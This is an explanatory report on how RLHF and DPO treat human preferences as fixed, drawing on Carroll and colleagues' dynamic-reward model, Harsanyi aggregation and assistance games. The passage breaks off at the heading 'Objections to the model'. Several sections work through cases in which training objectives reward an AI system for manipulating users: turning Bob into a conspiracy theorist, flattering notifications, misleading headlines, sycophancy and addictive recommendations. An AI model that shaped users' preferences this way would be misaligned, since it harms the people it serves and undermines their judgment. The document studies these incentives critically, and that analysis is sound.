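# The assumption of fixed human preferences in AI alignment: learned against desired preferences, and the loss of disagreement

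## How human feedback becomes one fixed objective

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people intend, prefer and value. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Nobody can write down in advance everything that makes a chatbot's answer good, but Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are much better at recognising a good answer than at defining one. So developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model towards the sort of answer people pick. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and colleagues popularised its modern form in 2017, and Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) still call it "arguably the most common approach" to alignment in *AI Value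 Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*.

The developer fits a single scoring function to all the choices people made as feedback, then trains the AI model to score well on it, as if those choices revealed one fixed set of preferences. Critics object that a person's preferences change, sometimes because of the AI system itself, that people often choose things they would not want on reflection, and that a single score hides disagreement between people. All three objections concern the fitting of the scoring function.

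### From two answers to one score

Suppose somebody asks an assistant, "I slept badly. Should I still go for my run this morning?" Answer A is to go back to bed, since missing one run does no harm. Answer B is to start the run and decide after ten minutes whether to turn back.

The model that wrote both answers has usually already had some training on good example answers. The developer shows the pair to paid labelers, also called annotators, and records which answer each one picks. Say a hundred labelers judge this pair and seventy pick A. The developer combines these picks with many others from other prompts and fits a reward model to them. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with a new last layer, so that it outputs a single number for an answer instead of generating text.

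To get from picks to numbers, the developer needs an assumption about how numbers produce picks. The popular choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write x for the prompt and r(x, A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(a labeler picks A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

The probability of each pick depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being picked, and as the gap grows, the higher-scoring option's chance approaches 100%. Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. For the morning run, where A received seventy picks out of a hundred, the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of A.

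The developer then trains the AI model itself. Write π for the model in training, π₀ for the model before this stage, and y for an answer. The aim is to find the π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The left-hand term is the average score of the model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two models answer identically. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β permits a larger difference between the models. Halpern and colleagues write the penalty with 1/β, so in their formulas a larger β permits the larger difference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text that people judged, and without a penalty the AI model may collapse onto one high-scoring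 answer.

In theory, this problem has an exact solution. The best π gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, and we ignore every other answer, the new model gives A 70% of the time when β = 1. When β = 0.5, it gives A about 84% of the time, which is more than the share of labelers who preferred A.

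Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the solution to solve for an answer's score, which equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, plus another term. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the developer can put the AI model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit them directly to the picks.

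*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) observes that DPO, despite its shortcut, shares RLHF's weakness of assuming that preferences are stable. Developers can and do repeat the cycle with new judgments, which keeps the data more current, but each round still produces a single function of the prompt and the answer.

### What the score leaves out

The function r(x, y) has two arguments. A fuller account of how people rate the two answers about the run would need at least three more, for example r(x, y; i, t, m), where i is the person, t is the time, and m is the frame of mind, either an impulse or a considered aim. A runner with a sore knee rates answer B differently from one who tends to be lazy, and the same runner rates it differently in January and in June. A person may also enjoy reading answer A at seven in the morning but generally want an assistant that gets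 them out of the door.

Researchers have described each of these indices. Halpern and colleagues give each annotator i an unobserved reward function r_i, and the pooled score stands in for all of them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal model called a Dynamic Reward MDP, in which the reward depends on a person's cognitive state at each moment. For frame of mind, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, so a person's wish for this minute and their aim for the year can both be real and can conflict.

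The seventy picks for A could have come about in several ways. Perhaps seventy of the labelers train too hard and want permission to rest, while thirty know they will skip the run unless somebody pushes them. Perhaps the hundred are much alike, and seventy happened to judge the answers after a bad night's sleep of their own. Or perhaps nearly all of them would choose B on a calm afternoon, and seventy picked A because it was nicer to read. The Bradley–Terry formula, taken literally, describes a fourth situation, in which everybody has the same two scores and each pick is a coin toss weighted by those scores. The fitted gap is 0.85 in all four situations, but they call for different behaviour. An assistant should ask about the person's training if the labelers have different training habits, ask how tired the person is if the labelers differed only in how they had slept, and give answer B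 if the picks for A were impulses.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) generalize this point in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They write a person's utility as u(a, z), where a is the answer and z is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the judgment but is not an input to the fitted function. The share of picks that go to a over b is then the share of cases, across all values of z, in which u(a, z) exceeds u(b, z). The developer fits a function of a alone to these shares. Their examples of z include the labeler's identity, the date of the comparison and lapses of rationality. Another of their examples doesn't involve human fickleness, since some labelers may have judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with all their picks pooled.

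They illustrate the harm with an imagined chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Its developer asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users (say 80%) come from richer families and prefer other content, so training reduces how often the chatbot mentions the grant. The majority gains a little, but the poorer pupils lose a great deal because they needed the information to see how they could afford college.

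One modelling choice therefore causes both problems this report covers. Averaging over i loses the differences between people, averaging over t loses how one person's preferences change from month to month, and averaging over m loses the gap between what that person picks and what they would stand by.

But some of the missing indices are harder to restore than others. A developer can store a labeler's identity and the date with each pick, though this takes money and reduces the labeler's privacy. There is no comparable way to record the labeler's frame of mind, because impulsive and considered clicks leave the same record. Keswani and colleagues encountered this problem when they followed more than 400 people through repeated choices about which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Even with dated choices from identified people, they found it hard to work out why an individual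 had changed, and they concluded that the choices would have to be supplemented with data on people's reasons.

Averaging over people also differs from averaging over time. Carroll and colleagues grant that the two problems have much in common, but an AI system's actions can influence which preferences a person comes to have later. An assistant that tells me to stay in bed every morning may lead me to like hearing it, but it does not turn me into another of the people being averaged over.

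Developers knew early on that their data did not represent human preferences in general. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) has a section called "Who are we aligning to?", which explains that the model was fitted to the preferences of hired labelers, whose choices were shaped by their instructions and by being paid. Those labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In July 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues) called the standard way of fitting a reward model "doubly-misspecified", because one person's preferences depend on context and "evolve over time", and because one reward function cannot represent a diverse society. It classed both problems as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. It also cited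 a 2016 proof by Zhao and colleagues that nobody can recover a mixture of different reward functions from yes-or-no preferences without further context.

### Learned, desired and differing preferences

A *learned preference* is one that a system infers from a person's choices, ratings or use, and then acts on. The idea comes from economics, where a "revealed" preference is one that an observer infers from someone's choices. A *desired preference* is one that a person, on reflection, would want to have or would want the system to serve.

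Learned preferences can differ from desired ones even when the statistics are sound. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks the kitchen to match. An owner who snacks every evening but means to stop would presumably get a kitchen full of snacks, even though the pantry had predicted their eating perfectly. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, claim more generally that algorithms which learn from behaviour fail to reflect what users prefer when psychological biases drive that behaviour.

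A desired preference is harder to observe than a learned one, and asking people to describe their choices does not fully reveal it. In the kidney study, participants who completed every session rated how much each fact about the patients had influenced their choices. These ratings recorded how participants believed they had chosen. Someone might admit to giving a patient's drinking a lot of weight and still not want a hospital to do so.

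*Preference heterogeneity* means real differences in what people prefer, as opposed to errors in measuring a preference they share. Keswani and colleagues list "flattening of preference heterogeneity" and "conflicts between learned and desired preferences" as known problems with assuming that preferences are static. Raw agreement rates are not enough to measure heterogeneity. If labelers agree 73% of the time, the remaining disagreements may come from different views, or from mistakes that tired labelers make despite sharing the same view.

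Psychologists and economists also use "learned preferences" to mean tastes that a person has acquired, often through exposure. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) review the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they encounter often. In one of their examples, students on a course were at first hostile to a person covered with a bag, and later became friendly. In this report, that is a change in the students' preferences, and "learned preference" always means the system's inference, whether or not the person's own taste has changed.

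A person's choice can change because their preferences, beliefs or values change, so the four need to be distinguished. A preference is a ranking of options, such as running over staying in bed. A belief is what a person takes to be true, for instance that exercise after a bad night causes injuries. Dropping that belief can reverse the ranking even if the person still cares about the same things. A value is something a person cares about and reasons from, such as health or keeping one's word. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from such values and reasons. A momentary choice is a single act, such as clicking on answer A, and is the only one of the four that a labeler's comparison records.

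## The case for treating preferences as fixed

People often choose differently without having changed what they want. Someone who stops buying a brand of bread because its price has doubled still likes the bread. Defenders of fixed preferences apply the same reasoning to cases that look like changes of taste.

### Stable tastes, changing circumstances

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They admitted that nobody could prove this directly, but defended it as a research policy. Economists who assume stable tastes have to explain new behaviour by looking for a change in prices, incomes or knowledge, instead of simply attributing it to a new taste.

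They separate what people buy from what people ultimately want. A household combines a concert ticket with its own time and skill to produce a "commodity", here music appreciation. Its utility function ranks these commodities. Nobody sells music appreciation, so it has only a "shadow price", meaning what it costs the household to produce a little more of it.

They apply this to a puzzle from the economist Alfred Marshall, who had observed that the more good music people hear, the more they tend to like it. Stigler and Becker write utility as U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else, and they keep U constant for life. M depends on listening time and on "music capital", the trained ear that past listening has built up. The shadow price of appreciation is then

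shadow price = w / MP − A

where w is the value of an hour, MP is the extra appreciation that another hour yields, and A is the value of the future time that today's listening will save by training the ear.

Suppose a listener's hour is worth $20, and ignore A. As a novice she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour, so a unit costs her $20. Years later she gets two units from an hour, so a unit costs $10, and she wants more of it. If she goes from two units a week to six, her listening rises from two hours to three. If she goes only to three units, it falls to an hour and a half. Somebody counting her hours would see a growing love of music in the first case and a fading one in the second, although her utility function has not changed in either.

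Stigler and Becker explain both heroin use and the effect of advertising without assuming that preferences change. Heroin use reduces the user's later capacity for euphoria, so a user may take more of the drug while getting less out of it. Advertising leads consumers to believe, correctly or incorrectly, that a product gives them more of some commodity, which lowers that commodity's shadow price.

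This is a good defence of stable tastes, but RLHF also needs people's rankings of particular answers to be stable. A reward model scores those answers, which are like the concert tickets, while the stable function U ranks what people get out of them. As the listener's ear improves, the best recording to play her changes even though U does not. A developer who accepted the whole theory would still have to give the reward model the person's current skill and knowledge, which change over time.

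The theory is also little help in judging influence. Honest teaching and false advertising can both lower a shadow price, so under the theory, an assistant that talks its user into something changes a price but not the user's tastes. This doesn't matter to economists who want to predict demand, but a designer also needs to know whether the user should mind the influence.

### Learning a preference that stays put

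The best-known defence in AI does not assume that anyone can write the fixed preference down. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell criticises the usual approach of giving a machine a definite objective. He proposes a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain about what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. The formal version is an "assistance game", in which a human and a robot share one payoff function. In the basic game, only the human knows this function. The robot starts by assigning a probability to each possible function, then updates these probabilities as it watches the human.

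Uncertainty about what its owner wants gives a robot a reason to accept correction. Say a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old letters, and it puts a 70% chance on the owner gaining 10 units of value and a 30% chance on the owner losing 10. Throwing the box out has an expected value of 4. If the robot announces its plan and leaves the off switch within reach, the owner will allow the plan in the good case and stop it in the bad one, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. A robot that was certain would gain nothing by waiting. The calculation assumes that the owner knows what they want and acts on it.

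Russell adds that uncertainty makes this difference only while the machine can still receive more evidence. If it can't, it can average over the payoff functions it considers possible and pursue the average as a definite objective. A reward model that nobody updates also functions much like a definite objective.

The owner may not know what they want either. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes a person trying out ways to organise a desk with a robot's help. The model builds on the "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which a player must discover which of several arms pays best. Here the arms are desk layouts, and the reward is how well a layout suits the person. In each round the person requests a layout, the robot sets up that one or a different one, and the person finds out how good it is. The robot sees the requests but never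 the rewards.

The person's requests can change from week to week while the average reward from each layout stays the same, so the person is learning about a fixed taste. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can help such a person, provided the person most often requests the layout that has worked best so far. The robot sets up every layout from time to time, but less and less often, and otherwise uses the one requested most. The pair then settle on the best layout in the long run, even if the person alone would have stopped trying others too early.

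The same model shows what goes wrong when a robot ignores the person's learning. Suppose it treats every request as a slightly noisy report of what the person already knows they like, and always sets up the most-requested layout. A person who tries a new layout once, on a bad day, may go back to the old one, and the robot will then keep the old one for good. Chan and colleagues also simulated five ways people might learn, and in four of them a robot that assumed the person already knew their preferences did worse than no robot at all. No real people took part, but the result weakens any defence of current practice that relies on people having settled tastes beneath their choices, because the usual way of fitting a model to those choices can miss those tastes.

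Philosophers and economists call the target of this kind of help an *informed preference*, which is what a person would prefer if they knew more. At any time, a person picks the option with the highest expected utility given what they know. New knowledge changes that choice, but not what they would choose if they knew everything relevant. Suppose a man orders prawns every Friday until a test shows he is allergic to them. His order changes, but an assistant that had known about the allergy could have served the same informed preference from the start. Much everyday change fits this description. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that the idea can cover corrected beliefs, discoveries about what one enjoys, and perhaps even what people would come to want if they thought harder about their values.

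Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the appeal to informed preferences a partial solution. People's values also change through drift, through choice, or through taking up a new way of life, and the later values need not be better informed than the earlier ones. A lawyer might leave her firm for a convent, for example. She has learned what convent life is like, as a defender of informed preferences can point out, but her old colleague has learned what another twenty years of law are like, and each prefers the life she has. An assistant couldn't work out from more information which of the two the young lawyer "really" wanted to become. People may also adapt to oppressive circumstances and stop wanting what they cannot have, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that this makes the adapted preferences more rational.

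Music is a borderline case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite practising an art to appreciate it better as an example of people deliberately changing their values, while Stigler and Becker hold that the practised listener's tastes have stayed the same. Stigler and Becker's description is plausible because the novice and the expert would probably agree that the expert gets more out of a concert. The lawyer and the nun have no such agreement, and giving them a single unchanging utility function assumes an answer to the question that divides them.

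### Adding up many people

For a group of people, the strongest argument for a single objective is a theorem. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, conceded that the naive idea of adding up everybody's happiness had not survived economists' criticism. He then reached a sum by another route. Applied to an AI system, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set it out, the argument has three main premises:

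1. Each person's preferences over outcomes, including gambles, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. These require, among other things, that the person can rank any two options and does so without going round in circles. Person i then acts as if maximising the expected value of some function Uᵢ.
2. The AI system's preferences satisfy the same axioms, which gives it a function U.
3. If everybody prefers x to y, the AI system prefers x to y.

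Assuming that people also agree on the probabilities, it follows that

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

with weights w that do not depend on x.

A small example shows where the sum comes from. It uses Harsanyi's original third premise, which the forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* states in terms of a "friendly AI": if everybody is indifferent between two options, so is the AI. Suppose an assistant orders lunch for Ana and Ben. Thai food is worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, pizza 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and sushi 0.5 to each. Going hungry is worth 0 to both, and we set it to 0 for the assistant too.

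Ana and Ben are each indifferent between sushi and a coin toss between Thai and pizza, so the assistant must be indifferent too. Its value for sushi is then halfway between its values for Thai and pizza. If those values are w₁ and w₂, sushi is worth 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂, which is the weighted sum. The assistant cannot add extra value to sushi for treating Ana and Ben equally.

A designer who wants a coherent system that never overrules a unanimous wish seems to have only the weights left to choose. Harsanyi argued that these should be equal, in a passage quoted in the online essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*. If someone had an equal chance of being put in the place of anyone in society, the expected utility of that gamble would be the average of everybody's utilities. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) observe that Mill, Sidgwick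 and Hare argued for utilitarianism but took the summing of utilities for granted, and they credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for summing.

Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten would not change the choices they describe, including her choices between gambles, so "equal weights" means nothing until somebody fixes a common scale. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a related objection. As Greaves (2017) summarises it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of the utilities that represent choices between gambles, but he did nothing to connect those utilities with well-being.

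Pairwise choices make the problem worse. The Bradley–Terry model can include a factor k, which multiplies the utility gap and measures how consistently a person picks the option they prefer. A careful labeler with k = 2 and a utility gap of 1 picks the preferred option about 88% of the time. So does a careless labeler with k = 1 and a utility gap of 2, to whom the choice matters twice as much. No number of picks is enough to tell the two labelers apart.

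In practice, developers pool people's picks without comparing how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its position in people's rankings. In a case like the Pell Grant one, seventy people might each gain 1 from answer A rather than B while thirty each lose 10. Harsanyi's sum with equal weights is 70 − 300 = −230, so B is better by that measure, but A wins when the picks are pooled. Researchers measure the worst case of such losses with a ratio called distortion. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports using a single objective, but RLHF can fit a different one to people's picks.

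### Noise, retraining and current instructions

Many developers would defend the assumption on more practical grounds. If people's contradictions are random errors, more data will cancel them out. Chan and colleagues prove a version of this for a person who already knows what they like but sometimes chooses wrongly. A robot that copies the person's most frequent choice makes only a limited number of mistakes on average, however long it runs. With two options, if the person picks the better one 90% of the time, the robot's expected total loss is at most 2.5 times the loss from one wrong choice. At 60%, the limit is about 50 times that loss.

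The proof assumes that each choice is an independent draw from fixed odds and that the best option is the one picked most often. More data therefore won't correct for a trend over time or a shared weakness for flattering answers. To tell a trend from noise, researchers must ask the same people again, as in the kidney study.

Developers can also retrain, so they need to assume only that preferences last until the next round of data. This is reasonable for many uses, and even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the static assumption where a system deals with people over fairly short periods and the wider social context can be set aside. Retraining also protects people from a system that keeps serving preferences they have given up. Carroll and colleagues describe an imaginary therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences once, while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging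 those patterns when he might otherwise have come to question them.

But new data can reflect the system's own influence. In another of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who does not want to see them. The first exposure scores −100 by his preferences at the time. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores +100, and over three or more steps the system gets a positive total by changing him. If the developer then retrained on Bob's latest ratings, the new reward model would fit them perfectly and give what the system had done a high score. This reply is strongest when the people who supply the ratings have also been talking to the system. Hired labelers who compare two answers from a stranger's conversation have had less exposure, though they too live in a society that uses these systems.

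The last practical defence is to have the system do whatever its user currently asks. The rule stays fixed while the requests vary, so no stored preference can go out of date. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If the assistant always follows her latest instruction, it can never help her keep a resolution, but if it follows the first, she can never change her mind. Either way, the assistant's designer has decided which of her instructions it obeys, a decision that following instructions was supposed to make unnecessary.

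## The view that no single moment's preferences can be the target

Alice told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asked it to order her some. Carroll and colleagues add a second version, in which the developer has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, soothing Alice's worries about her health led to more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. She keeps eating badly, ends up truly satisfied, and approves of what the assistant did. The Alice who made the first request might find this horrifying and call it manipulation.

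Asking Alice whether she is happy with her assistant cannot settle the matter, because the assistant helped shape the preferences behind her answer. But it isn't obvious that her earlier preferences should override her later ones for life. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's "selves" should judge an AI system, where a self is the person in a particular frame of mind. They find that each rule either rewards influence the person may not want or is so restrictive that the system can often do nothing.

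### A person who can change

Computer scientists usually describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a run of H steps, where H is called the horizon.

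A Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge the system's actions, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. At each step the world is in state s, the person is in state θ, and the system takes an action a. The world and the person then move to states s′ and θ′ with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). Each possible θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same step can get a different score depending on which cognitive state is used to evaluate it.

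Carroll and colleagues define R_θ as whatever the best available learning method would infer from a person in state θ. R_θ can therefore change even when the person's preferences do not. Someone who turns down breakfast because they have just eaten has not changed their tastes, and Carroll and colleagues agree that such cases should generally not count as preference changes. They include these cases anyway because current methods cannot reliably separate appetite, mood and belief from preference.

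In this model, Bob, who is won over by conspiracy theories, has two cognitive states, natural and influenced. Each exposure to the theories puts him in the influenced state for the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to the natural one. Natural Bob scores every exposure at −100, even those that would happen after he had become a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob scores every exposure at +100, even those that would happen after he had recovered. For simplicity, doing nothing scores 0.

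Ten exposures in a row are then worth −1,000 to natural Bob and +1,000 to influenced Bob. The best policy is never to show the material for natural Bob and always to show it for influenced Bob. This is *normative ambiguity*, which means no policy is optimal by every reward function the person could come to have.

A recommender system trained on clicks as they arrive uses neither of these totals. It scores each step by the Bob who is there at the time, so a run of constant exposure is worth

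−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Influence yields a total reward of 0 over two steps, 100 over three, and 800 over ten. It would still yield more than leaving Bob alone from H = 3 onward if natural Bob valued being left alone at 10 a step, because three steps without influence would total only 30. Natural Bob objects to all ten exposures, but only his objection to the first enters the sum.

To say that a system has influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an "inaction policy", written π_noop, that always does nothing. A policy π influences the person if

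P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

A system influences a person if the person's cognitive states develop differently, or with different probabilities, than they would have without the system. This includes unintended changes and side effects. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

Bob's numbers are extreme, but small gains can have the same effect. Suppose a permanent change in someone's outlook loses 100 points once, and afterwards they rate every step half a point higher than they otherwise would. The gains make up for the loss after 200 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove the general result for a simple class of DR-MDPs with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than the system could ever achieve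 without it, a long enough horizon makes influence optimal.

Scoring each step by the current self's preferences can even favour something that no self wants. In another of their examples, a person in an ordinary state gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to the system's interference. Interference moves them to a state in which they give 25 to being left alone and 20 to interference. For example, an app's flattering notifications might slightly annoy a woman whatever her mood, but put her in a mood to rate everything higher. Leaving her alone for ten steps earns 50. Sending nine notifications and stopping before the last step earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The objective therefore favours sending the notifications, even though she would rather do without them in both moods and the case has no normative ambiguity.

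### Judging by the first self

If the problem is that the system can influence the preferences later used to evaluate it, a designer could score everything by R_θ₀, the reward function the person had at the start. The system would then get no direct reward for influencing the person's later judgments. Natural Bob would be safe under this rule.

But suppose Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences. The best policy under those preferences is to keep showing him the material. If he recovered, the system would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, even though he now wanted it to stop. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They borrow the term from discussions of whole societies and apply it to a system that holds a single person to one reward function.

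The initial self can also want a change that makes the later self miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Their character, Derek, has one ambition above all others, which is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life and scores each step of it at −10. An assistant that serves his initial preferences keeps encouraging him because he originally wanted to be a poet. We could make that score as low as we like without changing the assistant's policy.

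Derek's case is harder to judge than Bob's. People often give up comfort for things they care about more, and a friend who had talked Derek out of poetry might have done him a disservice. The example shows that an objective designed to ignore changes in a person can still cause such a change, since the person may have to change to get what they originally wanted.

Carroll and colleagues also imagine a version of the cooking game *Overcooked* in which a human player and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and the player comes to enjoy carrying whichever item they carry. A player who initially likes carrying only plates could get more enjoyment from carrying onions, since there are more of them. If the robot maximises enjoyment as it happens, it has a reason to block the plates until the player gives in and carries onions. If it serves the player's initial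 taste, it has a reason to stop them from ever carrying an onion, in case they come to like it. The player would presumably prefer a robot that did not interfere.

### Eight rules for choosing the judge

The rules that Carroll and colleagues compare differ mainly in which reward functions they use to score each step. All but the last add up the scores over time, while the last compares policies by each self's total.

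| Objective | Which self judges | Existing practice it resembles | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self present at each step | Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks | Rewards turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The self at the end, looking back over everything | Standard RLHF, where people rate an answer after reading it | Ignores every earlier objection, so it favours influencing Bob even in a single step |
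| Initial reward | The self at the start | Learning a reward model once, then optimising it over long conversations | Locks in early preferences, or makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would probably have had without the system | Research proposals for limiting influence in recommender systems | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and still makes Derek a poet |
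| Constrained real-time reward | The self present at each step, with any influence forbidden | None; Carroll and colleagues propose it | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present self, judging one step only | Recommender systems that look one step ahead; RLHF on single answers | Chooses clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | Attempts to correct for people's cognitive biases | Requires the designer to choose, and can still move the person away from the chosen self |
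| ParetoUD | Every self the person could come to have, each with a veto | None; Carroll and colleagues propose it | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is a reasonable idea because people often understand a choice better afterwards. But a system that controls how someone changes can also control which preferences they have when they look back. In Derek's case, the best policy under final reward is to encourage him until the last step and then stop. This makes sense if Derek becomes ambitious again when the encouragement stops, because his ambitious preferences are then used to score all the steps of poetry he lived through while unhappy.

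RLHF appears twice in the table because its resemblance to these objectives depends on what counts as a step. If each answer is treated as a complete task, the training is myopic. But the rater judges the answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them, so RLHF also resembles final reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people or agree with them, can be understood this way. They also warn that all the matches in the table rely on simplifying assumptions, and the match with RLHF is looser when hired labelers rather than the system's users supply the ratings.

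The privileged-reward rule has no formal defect if the designer picks well, and choosing natural Bob gives a good result. But the designer had to know which self to privilege before writing the objective. A general-purpose assistant deals with people's diets, careers, religions and hobbies, and somebody would have to identify the right self for each.

### Why a shorter horizon is not enough

Showing Bob conspiracy theories increases the system's reward only from the third step, so a designer might stop the system from planning that far ahead. Carroll and colleagues agree that this can help. Some kinds of influence take many steps to carry out, so a system trained on short runs can't discover them. Other kinds, like the influence on Bob, are possible in a short run, but the run ends before later reward makes up for the initial loss.

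A system with a short horizon also ignores the later harm its influence does. Suppose a trusting reader gives a reward of 2 for an ordinary headline and 3 for a misleading one, but once misled gives 0 for every later headline. With a horizon of one step, the system picks the misleading headline. With a horizon of three steps, it no longer misleads the reader at the start, because that would earn 3 in total and three ordinary headlines earn 6. It still misleads the reader at the last step, because two ordinary headlines followed by a misleading one earn 7. A system that plans for a session of fixed length can therefore gain by misleading the reader at the end, since it doesn't count the rewards lost afterwards.

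YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender find ways to addict people, which take time to set up and bring gains only later. Carroll and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical case and say it is an open question whether recommender systems in use discover such strategies. There may be no horizon at which a recommender gains from neither clickbait nor addiction.

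Sometimes it is hard to know what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube was choosing videos by how much watch time each was expected to add to a user's whole session. Although the system picked one video at a time, its predictions included what the user would watch later. If the company repeatedly deploys such a system and retrains it on the resulting sessions, each round estimates the long-run value of each choice and then picks the best, as a round of reinforcement learning does. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, this process ends at the same policy as training with a long horizon. They add that real predictions are imperfect and audiences keep changing, so nobody knows how closely deployed systems approach this result.

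### Giving every self a veto

Much influence is welcome. People use language tutors and therapy chatbots because they want to change, so a rule that forbids all influence also forbids the service they came for. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose allowing influence that no self would object to. They call a policy π *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward of the whole run, as judged by the self in state θ. Each self compares the system with its absence and can reject it. From the policies that survive, the designer picks one that is Pareto-efficient among them, meaning that no other surviving policy is better for one self without being worse for another. The combined rule is ParetoUD.

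ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. An assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. The case is normatively ambiguous because the future cook would have preferred the cooking advice and the future teacher would have preferred the teaching advice. But the present Taylor and both future Taylors agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so ParetoUD allows the assistant to argue for either career. It doesn't require comparing how satisfied the cook and the teacher would be, so it avoids the problem of common scales that arose with Harsanyi's sum.

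For Bob, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing, which seems right. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she is energetic and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired and will resent it. Under the rule, the trainer must still do nothing because Diana objects when tired, so she stays on the couch.

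Each of the other seven objectives can produce a system that at least one of the person's selves considers worse than having no system. ParetoUD rules this out by definition, but it privileges inaction, because energetic Diana can veto a policy that is worse than doing nothing but cannot veto doing nothing. If every useful action has an opponent among the person's possible selves, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether the system should be built at all. That advice is rather drastic for an AI personal trainer, though reasonable for a system that spreads conspiracy theories.

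### Objections to the model

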